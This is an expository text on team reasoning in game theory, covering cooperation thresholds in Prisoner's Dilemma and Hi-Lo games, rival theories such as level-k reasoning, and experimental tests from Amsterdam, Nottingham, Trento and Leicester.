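In their example, two colleagues can work hard or do the minimum, and each acts for the pair, following its plan, with probability 1/3. Their individual payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their average payoff is 3 if both work hard, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. The plan that both work hard has an expected value of about 1.67, compared with 1.33 for the plan that only one does and 1 for the plan that neither does. The pair should therefore plan for both to work hard. This plan is worth making because even one hard worker raises the average, whereas a lone cooperator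 lowers it in Dilemma B.

### The threshold in Dilemma B

Suppose the team utility is the average payoff. In Dilemma B, it is 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The table compares planning to cooperate with planning to defect.

| Who identifies | Probability | Plan to cooperate | Plan to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ω² | 3 | 2 |
| Only one | 2ω(1 − ω) | 1 | 2 |
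| Neither | (1 − ω)² | 2 | 2 |

The plan to defect always yields 2. A plan for just one player to cooperate yields 2 − ω, which is always worse. The plan for both to cooperate yields 3 if both players identify, 1 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so its expected value is 3ω² − 2ω + 2. This exceeds 2 when ω is above 2/3, so a circumspect team reasoner cooperates above that threshold and defects below it.

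Gold gives a general formula for this critical value. We first rescale the team utility so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection is worth 0. Let u be the rescaled value when only one player cooperates. If u is negative, the critical value is:

ω* = 2u / (2u − 1)

In Dilemma B, u is −1, so ω* is −2/−3, or 2/3, as before.

If u is zero or positive, the best plan is to cooperate at any positive value of ω. This is the case in Dilemma A, where the average payoff is 2.5 if only one player cooperates and 1 if neither does. Gold and Colman point out that a team reasoner who wants the largest total payoff would cooperate there even if she were certain her partner would defect and leave her with nothing.

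These results depend on the team utility. If the team cared only about the payoff of its worse-off member, the same formula would give a threshold of 1/2 in Dilemma A and 8/9 in Dilemma B.

In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, if players who don't identify hunt rabbit, the threshold is 3/4. A selfish hunter needs the same confidence in her partner, because rabbit pays the same whatever the other hunter does, so hunting stag alone lowers only the hunter's own payoff. The plan to hunt stag therefore raises the pair's expected payoff only if it raises the expected payoff of each hunter who follows it. Circumspect team reasoning doesn't reduce the confidence needed to hunt stag here, but a team reasoner who knows ω has the probability she needs, which a selfish hunter can't derive from her partner's rationality.

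Bacharach used the model to explain why people disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden cite a review in which 40 to 50 per cent of participants typically cooperated in one-shot games, and note that some people find cooperation obviously rational while others think this of defection. On Bacharach's account, each group is right about the problem as it sees it.

But the model can explain only some cooperation rates. If the team's plan is to cooperate and everyone else defects, the cooperation rate is ω. So in Dilemma B, if team utility is the average and the estimate of ω is accurate, the model predicts that either nobody cooperates or at least two thirds do. A rate of 45 per cent would fit Dilemma A, but in Dilemma B it would count against at least one of these assumptions.

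### Benefactors and members judge the same plan differently

Benefactors share the team's goal but reason individually. Suppose each player in Dilemma B is a benefactor with probability ω and otherwise defects. If a benefactor expects other benefactors to cooperate, cooperating gives her an expected team utility of 3ω + (1 − ω) = 1 + 2ω, and defecting gives ω + 2(1 − ω) = 2 − ω. Cooperating is therefore better when ω exceeds 1/3.

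When ω is between 1/3 and 2/3, benefactors can therefore settle on cooperation even though joint defection would be better for the pair. At ω = 1/2, cooperation among benefactors yields an average team utility of 1.75, while joint defection would yield 2. A benefactor can't fix this alone, because if the others keep cooperating, defecting lowers the team utility she expects from 2 to 1.5. Team reasoners compare whole plans, so they would plan to defect, which means that thinking as a team can lead to less cooperation than sharing the team's goal does.

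Joint defection also remains an equilibrium among benefactors at every value of ω, even above 2/3, where the plan to cooperate would be better.

Now consider a team reasoner who already knows that she identifies with the pair. She can ignore the cases in which she doesn't. Given that, the plan to cooperate yields 3 with probability ω and 1 otherwise, an expected value of 1 + 2ω. This is at least the 2 that joint defection yields once ω reaches 1/2. So the same sum in Dilemma B has three thresholds:

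| Who judges | What she compares | Cooperation is better when ω is above |
|---|---|---|
| A benefactor who expects other benefactors to cooperate | Her own two actions | 1/3 |
| A team reasoner who knows that she identifies | Joint cooperation and joint defection | 1/2 |
| A planner who doesn't know who will identify | Joint cooperation and joint defection | 2/3 |

An example with 100 pairs and ω at 1/2 shows why a member's view differs from the planner's. On average, both players identify in 25 pairs, only one does in 50, and neither does in 25. The plan to cooperate helps 25 pairs and harms 50, so a planner rejects it. But 100 people in these pairs identify, and 50 of them have a partner who identifies too, so each has an even chance of being in a pair that the plan helps. A successful pair contains two members and an unsuccessful one contains only one, so the plan succeeds for a larger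 share of members than of pairs. A member who knows that she identifies also rules out the cases in which she would have let her partner down.

Bacharach's rule uses the planner's view. Gold describes his team reasoners as acting on probabilities they hold in advance, which gives pairs a higher payoff on average. If ω is 0.6 and members instead follow their own view, they cooperate and pairs average 1.88, less than the 2 they would get from joint defection.

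However, perhaps no one ever occupies the planner's position. In Gold and Sugden's presentation, players learn ω only by coming to identify with the group. To take the planner's position, a team reasoner would then have to imagine choosing a policy for the pair before knowing who will carry it out. She would be imagining a role like that of the director in Bacharach's basic model, who chooses for everyone. But imagining this is an extra step in her reasoning, and it changes what she does when ω is between 1/2 and 2/3.

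### When circumspection recommends Low

Circumspect team reasoning can even recommend Low in Hi-Lo. Suppose that players who don't identify choose Low. If team reasoners plan to choose High, the pair gets 2 each when both identify, 0 when only one does, and 1 when neither does, so the plan's expected value is 3ω² − 2ω + 1. Planning to choose Low yields 1 for certain, so High is the better plan only when ω exceeds 2/3.

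This would be awkward for a theory whose main attraction is that it explains why people choose High, but whether it happens depends on what players who don't identify with the team do. If they choose High, the team should too, and even if they choose at random, High is still the best plan at every positive value of ω. Circumspection favours Low only if they choose Low more than two thirds of the time. Since nearly everyone chooses High in experiments, a team reasoner would rarely have reason to expect that.

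In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner can't predict what individual reasoners will do from their rationality alone, so the theory needs an account of the other players.

It also matters whether those individual reasoners know ω. Bacharach assumed that every player does. If so, a large enough share of team reasoners can lead the others to choose High. Suppose everyone knows that ω is above 2/3. Team reasoners then plan to choose High even if the others choose Low. The others can foresee this, so High becomes their best reply too, and joint Low is no longer an equilibrium. When ω is below 2/3, everyone choosing High and everyone choosing Low are both equilibria, so even team reasoners face the original problem again.

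In Gold and Sugden's version, only players who identify with the group know ω, and the others may go on choosing Low. One reason for this change, Gold and Colman explain, is that Bacharach often compared framing to seeing, and someone who lacks the concept of "we" could hardly estimate how many people use it. But a frame might instead be a way of looking at the problem that a player both notices and accepts, in which case an individual reasoner could recognize team reasoning in others without using it herself.

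### Exploitation and Sugden's demand for assurance

Bacharach's team reasoners can cooperate with someone who defects. In Dilemma B, a team reasoner who cooperates has at most a 1/3 chance of meeting a defector, because team reasoners stop cooperating when ω falls below 2/3. In Dilemma A, there is no such limit if they care about the average payoff.

Cooperators can also lose out on average, even when their plan is good for the pair. Suppose ω is 0.7 in Dilemma B. A cooperator expects 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3, or 1.5, while a player who doesn't identify defects and expects 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3, or 3.4. The average across all players is 2.07, slightly more than the 2 that everyone would get from mutual defection, but only the defectors gain. Cooperators average more than 2 only if ω is above 4/5.

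For Bacharach this is no objection, because a team reasoner is trying to do what is best for the team. Sugden does object, because he thinks that team reasoning should not leave people worse off. According to Gold, his mutually assured team reasoning therefore adds a condition. A player acts on team reasoning only if she has reason to believe two things about every other member:

1. The member identifies with the group and accepts its goal.
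2. The member endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.

In Sugden's sense, a person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she already accepts, using rules of inference she accepts. Public commitments or long experience of how people in a population behave could provide such a reason. Gold and Colman add the example of an announcement over a loudspeaker.

They take the condition to mean, in effect, that a player won't team reason unless ω is 1. If ω is 0.95 in Dilemma B, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates and Sugden's doesn't. Sugden's player will therefore never knowingly risk exploitation, but she could still be exploited if she draws a false conclusion from experience.

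Sugden's protection against exploitation can also prevent cooperation between willing partners. His second condition refers to the kind of reasoning that it helps to define, so two people who would both cooperate if assured of each other may both hold back. Neither is making a mistake, since neither has reason to believe that the other will cooperate. Even in Hi-Lo, where nobody can gain by double-crossing a partner, they may be left with individual reasoning, which doesn't tell them what to choose. Sugden has to answer that assurance comes from outside the game, which is plausible among neighbours with a shared history but less so among anonymous strangers.

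### Smerilli's wavering players

Neither thinker explains how large ω will be in a given game. Bacharach acknowledged this as an important gap in his theory. The economists Tan and Zizzo propose that team reasoning becomes more likely as the players' interests become more harmonious, which they measure by how closely the payoffs correlate.

Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, shows that the correlation between players' payoffs can fail to show whether they face a dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is −0.8. Swapping the two cells in which only one player cooperates leaves the correlation unchanged but makes cooperation dominant. Individual reasoning and team reasoning then both lead to mutual cooperation, so the players no longer have a dilemma.

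Smerilli instead develops Bacharach's remark that the thought of a double-cross might stop someone from identifying with a group. A player who is about to cooperate may realize that her partner could be counting on this and planning to defect. To have that thought, she must consider the game both as a team member and as an individual. Bacharach's basic theory does not allow for this, because a player who sees the game as a problem for the group goes on to team reason.

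In Smerilli's model, players can waver between individual and team reasoning. A player who reasons individually in a Prisoner's Dilemma arrives at mutual defection, then notices that the pair could do better, which tempts her to reason as a team member. She then arrives at mutual cooperation, but notices that either player could gain by defecting, which tempts her back to individual reasoning. In Hi-Lo, the wavering stops at joint High because neither the pair nor either player could do better.

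Let W be what the team would gain by leaving the individual solution. Let I measure what the players could gain by each leaving the team solution alone. If the chance of switching in either direction is proportional to the temptation, the long-run probability that a player is reasoning individually is:

I / (I + W)

In one of Smerilli's examples, the team's best outcome gives each player 10, but either player could get 20 by deviating alone. In the only equilibrium, each gets 1. Each player's temptation to deviate is therefore 10. Smerilli adds the two temptations, so I is 20 and W is 9, and a player reasons individually with probability 20/(20 + 9), or 20/29.

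The same method gives a probability of 2/3 for individual reasoning in both Dilemma A and Dilemma B, which leaves 1/3 for team reasoning. But the model allows other ways to combine the temptations, and averaging them would give 1/2 in both games. Smerilli reports 1/2 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, although adding the temptations, as in her example, would give 2/3 for individual reasoning. The model therefore doesn't predict a definite cooperation rate until someone specifies how to combine the temptations.

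Smerilli leaves out circumspection to keep the model simple, so a player who ends up team reasoning cooperates without allowing for her partner's wavering. Fear of a double-cross makes players cooperate less often, but it doesn't protect those who do cooperate. If the two players waver independently, a cooperator in either dilemma meets a defector two thirds of the time when we add the temptations and half the time when we average them.

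Combining the two models changes this prediction. Suppose team reasoners know that ω is 1/3 or 1/2 and care about the average payoff. They still cooperate in Dilemma A but defect in Dilemma B, because both values are below 2/3. The combined model therefore predicts some cooperation in Dilemma A and none in Dilemma B, while Smerilli's model predicts the same rate in both. But more cooperation in Dilemma A would not show that people reason circumspectly, because individuals who care about the pair's total payoff also have more reason to cooperate there.

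## Rival explanations of choosing High

Circumspect team reasoners need to know what players who don't identify with the group will do. In Hi-Lo, the most widely used model of limited individual reasoning predicts that these players will choose High too. This helps the team reasoner decide, but raises the question of whether we need team reasoning to explain why players choose High.

### One step ahead of a random partner

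Level-k theory, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the mid-1990s, sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about her partner, and modellers usually assume that she picks each option with equal probability. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 partner, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, which Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 2004, each player makes the best reply to a mixture of all the levels below her own.

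Nagel found evidence of these levels in a guessing game. Players chose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. Random numbers average 50, so a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Many people chose numbers near 33 or 22.

In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player treats her partner's actions as equally likely, so she expects 1 from High and ½ from Low and chooses High. A level-2 player is certain that her partner will choose High, so she chooses it too. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player thinks that some partners always choose High and the rest choose it half the time, so High is again her best reply. Only level-0 players ever choose Low, and modellers often assume that such players exist only in the minds of level-1 players.

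We should therefore expect nearly everyone to choose High whether or not anyone reasons as a team. Level-k players choose it without team utility, group identification or concern for their partners. The Hi-Lo argument relied on the premise that players who reason only by best replies can't choose between equilibria. That is true if they have to derive their beliefs from common knowledge of rationality. A level-1 player also reasons by best replies, but she starts with an assumed belief about her partner, which is enough to give her a best reply. Learning agents that start from random play are in a similar position. So the choice of High is evidence for team reasoning only if we can rule out this simpler explanation.

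The main reply is that every level-k player above level 0 assumes that her partner reasons less than she does. Two level-1 players each wrongly assume that the other picks at random, and a level-2 player assumes that her partner is at level 1. Hi-Lo is a puzzle when a player thinks she is facing her equal, and no player at any level thinks this. Colman and Gold therefore classify level-k theory as a psychological explanation of nonrational behaviour, while team reasoning is meant as a theory of rational choice.

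This reply does not refute level-k theory as an account of what people actually do, though, since people can easily underestimate each other, and in Hi-Lo this mistake does not lower their payoffs.

### Mind-readers, bargainers and mutual supporters

Several other theories also try to explain coordination without team reasoning.

**Social projection.** Most people expect others to behave as they do. A player who expects this in Hi-Lo thinks she will get 2 if she chooses High and 1 if she chooses Low. Her calculation resembles a Kantian player's, except that she is predicting what the other player will do. Colman and Gold note that it can also be criticized as magical thinking.

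Colman and Bacharach proposed a version of **strong Stackelberg reasoning** in 1997. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's market model, in which one firm moves first and another responds. A player chooses as though her partner could foresee her choice and would make the best reply to it. If she chooses High, he replies with High and she gets 2, and if she chooses Low, he replies with Low and she gets 1, so she chooses High. According to Colman and Gold, she doesn't have to believe that he can read her mind, because she uses this assumption only to clarify the logic of the game. But then it isn't obvious why the result gives her a reason to choose High.

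This rule doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dilemma A, a partner who foresaw cooperation would defect and leave her with 0, so she defects and gets 1. But the rule can produce cooperation when combined with prosocial payoffs. If both players in Dilemma B care about their total payoff, a partner who foresees cooperation also cooperates, for a total of 6, while one who foresees defection also defects, for a total of 4. She therefore cooperates, as a team reasoner would.

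Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater suggest that people use **virtual bargaining**, in which they consider what they would agree to do if they could negotiate, and then do it without negotiating. In Hi-Lo they would agree on High. Of the rival explanations, this is the closest to team reasoning, because bargainers also compare whole outcomes and not just their own actions. Unlike team reasoners, each bargainer can be looking after herself, so the pair needs no team utility. But a player who wants only her own best payoff still needs a reason to expect her partner to keep to an agreement they never made.

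**Berge equilibrium.** In a two-player Berge equilibrium, named after the mathematician Claude Berge, neither player can raise the *other's* payoff by switching alone, whereas in a Nash equilibrium neither can raise her own. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in both dilemmas, since switching from defection to cooperation always helps the other player. In Hi-Lo, a player who leaves joint High lowers her partner's payoff from 2 to 0, and one who leaves joint Low lowers it from 1 to 0. Both are therefore Berge equilibria, so the concept doesn't solve Hi-Lo, as Colman notes. Like pure altruism, it fails because it has each player support whatever the other is doing.

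### When the best choice is the unattractive one

All of these theories except Berge equilibrium predict High, so experimenters have to use other games to tell them apart. Some games offer several identical best outcomes and a unique outcome that is slightly worse. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used such games to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. In a typical game, players got 10 each if they matched on any one of four options, 9 each if they matched on a fifth, and nothing otherwise. The labels did not help them choose among the 10s.

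As in the similar game that Karpus and Gold discuss, team reasoners should choose the 9, because two players who aim for a 10 match only a quarter of the time. A level-1 player who thinks her partner is equally likely to pick any option expects 10 × 1/5 = 2 from a 10 and 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 from the 9, so she picks a 10.

Large majorities chose the 9 in the Amsterdam experiment, but in the Nottingham experiment people chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. The rest of the evidence also conflicted, and Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

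Bardsley and colleagues speculated, plausibly, that the Amsterdam and Nottingham results differed in the games with a 9 because people carried over a habit from other games. Both experiments also included games in which all matches paid the same and only the labels differed. In Amsterdam, the labels made one option the odd one out. Players who had learned to look for the odd one out may have noticed that the 9 was unique, while players in Nottingham had no such prompt.

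The 2010 experiments also tested a version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose whatever stands out to them. Experimenters can identify these options by asking people to pick one when nothing depends on matching. An earlier study by Judith Mehta and colleagues had shown that people who had to match on a whole number tended to say 1, but 1 was not the most common answer when people simply named any number. The 2010 experiments found similar differences in some games. If people coordinate on an option that few of them would otherwise pick, they are probably looking for one that would work for both of them. In many other games, though, the options that stood out did predict people's choices.

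Even the Amsterdam result doesn't rule out the explanation that players expect their partner to choose at random. Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal points revisited* that players may describe their options to themselves as "a 10" and "the 9". Suppose a level-1 player thinks that her partner is equally likely to choose either description, and that a partner who chooses "a 10" then picks one of the 10s at random. She expects 9 × 1/2 = 4.5 from the 9 and only 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 from any particular 10. So she chooses the 9 too, and the game no longer distinguishes between the theories.

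### Matching numbers at a risk

Bardsley and Ule avoided this problem by using a game that Herbert Gintis proposed in 2003. Each of two players chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger number. The players' payoffs are always equal, so concern for fairness or for the partner doesn't affect the best choice.

The pair does best if both choose 10. But against a partner who picks at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, because it wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. Choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2 on average, the smallest possible loss. Players at higher levels expect their partners to choose 2 or 3, so they choose 2 or 3 as well.

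In the first experiment, 44 people at the University of Amsterdam played this game under two conditions. In one, both players chose freely. In the other, a computer picked one player's number at random, and the other player knew this. If people normally treat their partners' choices as random, they should choose much the same way in both conditions.

| | Both players choose | A computer picks the partner's number at random |
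|---|---|---|
| Chose 10 | 64% | 14% |
| Chose 2 or 3 | 7% | 11% |

Most people chose the team's number when their partner was free to choose, and 68 per cent changed their number when a computer chose at random instead. But they were bad at replying to random choices. Their most common answer to the computer was 1, which never has better odds than 2 and can win less. The small number of 2s and 3s is therefore weak evidence against level-k theory by itself, since people may have tried to find the best reply and failed. The difference between the two conditions is stronger evidence, because it shows that people did not treat a free partner like a random one.

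A second experiment made the team's choice harder to work out, so that players might begin to doubt each other. Different participants played each of its three versions. In the easiest, matching on a prime number paid the full amount and matching on any other number paid half, so 7 was best. Players had to simplify factorials in another version, where 8 was best, and solve an equation with powers in the third, where 5 was best.

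| Version | Participants | Chose the team's number | Chose a best reply to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes (7) | 30 | 46% | 7% |
| Factorials (8) | 28 | 50% | 4% |
| Powers (5) | 32 | 50% | 25% |

The team's number changed from version to version, but it was always the most common choice. So people in the first experiment probably didn't choose 10 just because it is a conspicuous number.

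The same people then played with a partner whose number a computer had set to the team's best choice. If everyone had already been team reasoning, this should have made no difference. But 35 of the 90 people changed their number, and 26 of these had chosen a lower number with a free partner. Some may have been worried about what a free partner would do. Still, only 7 per cent of all participants showed the pattern that level-k theory predicts, finding the team's number with the computer but choosing a low number with a free partner. Bardsley and Ule also concede that the supposedly harder versions may not have been much harder, because the share who found the right number with the computer didn't fall steadily.

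These results count against the random-partner explanation, but team reasoning isn't the only other way to explain them. A strong Stackelberg reasoner expects her partner to match whatever she chooses, so she chooses 10 in the first experiment and 7, 8 and 5 in the second, as a team reasoner does. Some level-k theorists assume that level-0 players go for the largest prize instead of choosing at random. A level-1 player would then match that choice, so level-k theory would also make the same prediction as team reasoning.

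### When the circles tempt each player differently

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games that separate these explanations. In April 2014, 126 students at the University of Trento each played 18 games and learned the results only at the end. In each game, two players each chose one of three circles containing payoffs in euros. If they chose the same circle, they got the payoffs in it. Otherwise, they got nothing.

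In every game, the first two circles offered the same pair of payoffs. If the two payoffs differed, the player who got the larger one in the first circle got the smaller one in the second. Only the circles' positions on the screen clearly distinguished them. Two players who aimed for those circles would match only about half the time, so team reasoners should always choose the third circle. The table gives seven of the games, with the share of players who chose the third circle and the share that level-k theory predicts for players above level 0.

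| First two circles | Third circle | Level-k prediction | Chose third circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | None | 1.6% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | None | 13.5% |
| 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | Half | 19.8% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | None | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | None | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | None | 88.9% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 11 | All | 96.0% |

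The clearest evidence against the rival explanations is the game in which 88.9 per cent of the students chose the third circle, which offered each player 10. A level-1 player chooses the circle that offers her 11, as does a level-0 player who goes for the largest prize. A strong Stackelberg reasoner also chooses it, because she expects her partner to follow her there. If both players reason in any of these ways, they choose different circles and get nothing. The students' choice only makes sense if they were looking for an outcome on which both could coordinate.

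Adding aversion to inequality doesn't give level-k theory a plausible explanation either. In the game where 69 per cent chose 9 each, a level-1 player would have to prefer 9 for both players to 10 for herself and 9 for her partner. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this requires β above 1, so she would be willing to throw away a euro just to avoid being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out as very implausible.

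But team reasoning fails just as badly in other games. In one, two players who matched on either of the first two circles got 10 each, and two who matched on the third got 9 each. Only 13.5 per cent chose the third circle, though a pair who both chose it were certain of 9 each, while choosing between the other two offered an average of about 5. The circles' positions on the screen don't explain this. Even in the layout with the strongest bias, choices between the other two circles split 218 to 129, which would give a pair only a 53 per cent chance of matching.

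Faillo and colleagues identify two conditions that affect whether people choose the team's best option. People are more likely to choose it if it pays both players equally. For example, changing the third circle from 8 and 7 to 8 each raised the share of players choosing it from 1.6 to 43.7 per cent. People are less likely to choose it if every other option would, if the players matched on it, be better for at least one player and worse for neither. They may see that both 10s are better than a 9 without noticing that they have no way to agree on which 10. In another experiment that Faillo and colleagues cite, players sent their partners written advice and very rarely mentioned this difficulty.

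This also helps to explain the conflict between the Amsterdam and Nottingham results. The 9 was a good choice only for players who realized that the 10s were hard to coordinate on, and the Amsterdam labels may have prompted that thought. This explanation is incomplete, because Nottingham players didn't favour the 10s either.

A defender of team reasoning could assume that some team reasoners naively aim for the best outcome without considering whether the pair can reach it, and that more sophisticated players avoid the 9 because they expect naive players to do this. Faillo and colleagues accept that such a model could fit their main results. They doubt it because of experiments by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, who asked Chicago students to match each other's choice of "Sears Tower" or "AT&T Building". Students did well when both matches paid the same, but no better than chance when each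 player slightly preferred a different match. The famous Sears Tower stood out just as much in both cases, so a team reasoner who could use it to coordinate in one should have been able to do so in the other.

### Larger games and harder thinking

In 2014, Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence compared level-1 reasoning, strong Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning in two experiments. They used games in which each player had three or four actions, designed so that the three theories predicted different choices. Most of the games were asymmetric, and none had a payoff-dominant outcome. Colman and Gold report that level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, especially in the four-action games. Strong Stackelberg reasoning also did well in the three-action games, and team reasoning had some success in both sets of games.

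This seems to conflict with Bardsley and Ule, who found little sign of replies to random play. Faillo and colleagues suggest that the larger tables were too hard for people to think through. A level-1 player can ignore her partner's reasoning and choose the row with the highest average payoff to herself, so people may do this when they are overwhelmed. But Bardsley and Ule tried to make their games harder, and people still mostly chose the team's number.

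Part of the answer may be that the games were difficult in different ways. Bardsley and Ule's players had to do more arithmetic, but once they had done it, they could see what both players wanted. In Colman, Pulford and Lawrence's games, players also had to decide what would be best for a pair with conflicting interests. Team reasoning provides the least definite guidance when interests conflict, and the Trento results suggest that people are less likely to use it then.

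The disagreement does not seem to come mainly from differences between people. In Trento, most students chose as level-k theory predicts in some games and as team reasoning predicts in others. Faillo and colleagues found some individual variation but no clear division into types, apart from a possible minority of under 10 per cent who always reasoned as a team. Hi-Lo has the features that encouraged the choice team reasoning predicts in Trento, since its best outcome gives both players the same payoff and no other outcome is better for both. But one step of individual reasoning also leads to High, so someone who often reasons as a team may not be doing so when she chooses it.

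## Experiments that separate team reasoning from social preferences

Evidence against level-k theory doesn't show that cooperators reason as a team, because they may instead be reasoning as individuals who care about their partners. Both kinds of player often make the same choice in a dilemma, so experimenters need situations in which they would choose differently.

### What a discriminating test needs

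One option is to use a game in which no plausible weight on the partner's payoff would lead an individual to make the team's choice. The experimenter must decide in advance which weights are plausible. It would be odd, for instance, to value a stranger's payoff more than one's own, or to throw away money just to avoid being ahead.

A player's choice also depends on what she expects her partner to do. In Dilemma B, a player who values her partner's payoff at half her own cooperates if she is sure that he will, and defects if she is sure that he won't. So unless the experimenter knows what the players expect, moderate concern for others combined with optimism about what their partners will do can explain a lot of cooperation.

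When a game always pays both players the same amount, as Hi-Lo does, concern for a partner can't change which action is better, so it can't explain why players make the team's choice. But an individual may still reach that choice without team reasoning, as a level-1 player does when she assumes that her partner chooses at random.

Experiments can also keep the payoffs fixed and vary how strongly the players identify with each other. Team reasoning theorists expect stronger identification to lead players to make the team's choice more often. In a dilemma, though, stronger identification could also make players care more about each other or trust each other more, and then individual reasoners would cooperate more often. The most informative experiment would therefore vary identification in a game where both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, and ask each player what they expect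 the other to do.

### Charity, crops and poker

Colman and colleagues ran two experiments with the same 81 people, mostly undergraduates, recruited through the University of Leicester. In the first, participants read four short stories and chose one of five options in each. Each option assigned one amount to the chooser and another to an anonymous partner, who was choosing from the same list. Each player's payoff was the amount she assigned to herself plus the amount her partner assigned to her. At the end, the experimenters picked one story at random and paid everyone for it.

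In each story, the team option had the largest total and the selfish option had the largest amount for the chooser. Of the other three options, one gave the partner the most, one split the money most equally, and one gave the chooser the biggest lead over the partner. Together, these three were never chosen by more than 22 per cent of the participants. The table gives the amounts in pounds, with the chooser's amount first.

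| Story | Team option | Selfish option | Chose team option | Chose selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | 5, 6 | 6, 4 | 59% | 35% |
| Collecting for a campaign against modified crops | 4, 6 | 6, 3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | 5, 6 | 6, 2 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | 4, 5 | 5, 2 | 22% | 59% |

In the charity story, each player got £11 if both chose the team option and £10 if both chose the selfish option. The players kept the money whatever the story was about. Colman and colleagues expected stories about good causes to prompt people to think as a group, and stories about winning to prompt them to think as individuals. The choices followed that pattern, although in the crops story the team option's lead over the selfish one could easily be due to chance.

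As Sugden objects in a published comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, all four games are decomposable. The poker story shows why this is a problem. Switching from the selfish option to the team option costs the chooser £1 and gives her partner £3 more, whatever he does. If we leave out the other three options and subtract the £7 that each gets when both are selfish, the game is:

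| Costs 1, gives 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who maximizes x + wy changes her utility by 3w − 1 when she cooperates. She therefore cooperates if she values her partner's payoff at more than a third of her own, whatever she expects him to do. A team reasoner who wants the largest total also cooperates, because the total is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. Even a circumspect team reasoner who thinks her partner will probably defect should cooperate, since the pair does better with one cooperator than with none. Cooperation is therefore the best choice under both models when w is above one third, however confident the player is in her partner.

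Colman and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partners to choose. In each of the stories about good causes, about 77 per cent of those who chose the team option expected their partners to choose it too. Team reasoning theorists would predict this, but so would anyone who thinks people expect others to behave like themselves. The stories also closely resemble the questions psychologists use to measure social value orientation.

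The differences between the stories are harder to explain with stable social preferences. To prefer the team option to the selfish one, a player has to give her partner's payoff more than 1/2 the weight of her own in the charity story and 2/3 in the crops story, but only 1/4 in the prize draw and 1/3 in poker. So anyone who chose the team option in the charity story out of concern for her partner should have chosen it in the poker story too. Yet at least 37 per cent of the participants chose it in the charity story but not in the poker story. The stories must have changed something other than the payoffs. They may have led people to think as a group, or made individuals care more about the total when the money was supposedly for a good cause.

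### Five games with a poor equilibrium

The second experiment followed immediately and had no stories. The participants played five games with three actions each, which the experimenters described in words instead of tables, again for real money. In every game joint E was the only Nash equilibrium, and joint C would have paid both players more. The games are symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe them. In the first game a player earned these amounts in pounds:

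| Game 1 | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| She chooses D | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| She chooses E | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is E, and the best reply to E is E. Under standard theory, both players should therefore choose E, which pays them £6 each. A team reasoner chooses C because the players get £8 each if both choose it.

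More than half of the participants chose C in all five games. C was significantly more popular than E in Games 1, 3 and 4, but not in Games 2 and 5. Colman and colleagues concluded that team reasoning predicts these choices better than orthodox game theory does.

That comparison leaves out D, though, which 32 per cent chose in Game 1 and 40 per cent in Game 3. It also tests team reasoning only against equilibrium play. Sugden's comment suggests that some participants were team reasoners while others behaved as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. We can check this by working out which action has the highest average payoff for a player whose partner picks at random. In Game 1, the average payoff is 6 for C, 7 for D and about 6.67 for E, so a level-1 player chooses D. The last column of the table gives the weight on the partner's payoff above which such a player would choose C instead.

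| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Level-1 choice | Weight needed for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D | 3 |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E | 1/6 |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C | None |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E | 5/4 |

Sugden's explanation fits four of the games well. In Games 1, 2 and 5, a little over half of the players chose the team's action, and most of the others chose what a selfish level-1 player would choose. In Game 4, team reasoning and level-1 reasoning both lead to C, and 86 per cent of players chose it. Colman and colleagues attribute the strong results in Games 1 and 4 to the large gap between the combined payoffs from joint C and joint E, but this gap is £4 in both games, so it can't explain why so many more players chose C in Game 4.

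The mixture fits Game 3 less well. If half of the participants were team reasoners and the rest were indifferent between C and D, about three quarters should have chosen C. The mixture could still fit if most of the level-1 players chose D, perhaps because it offered a chance of £10.

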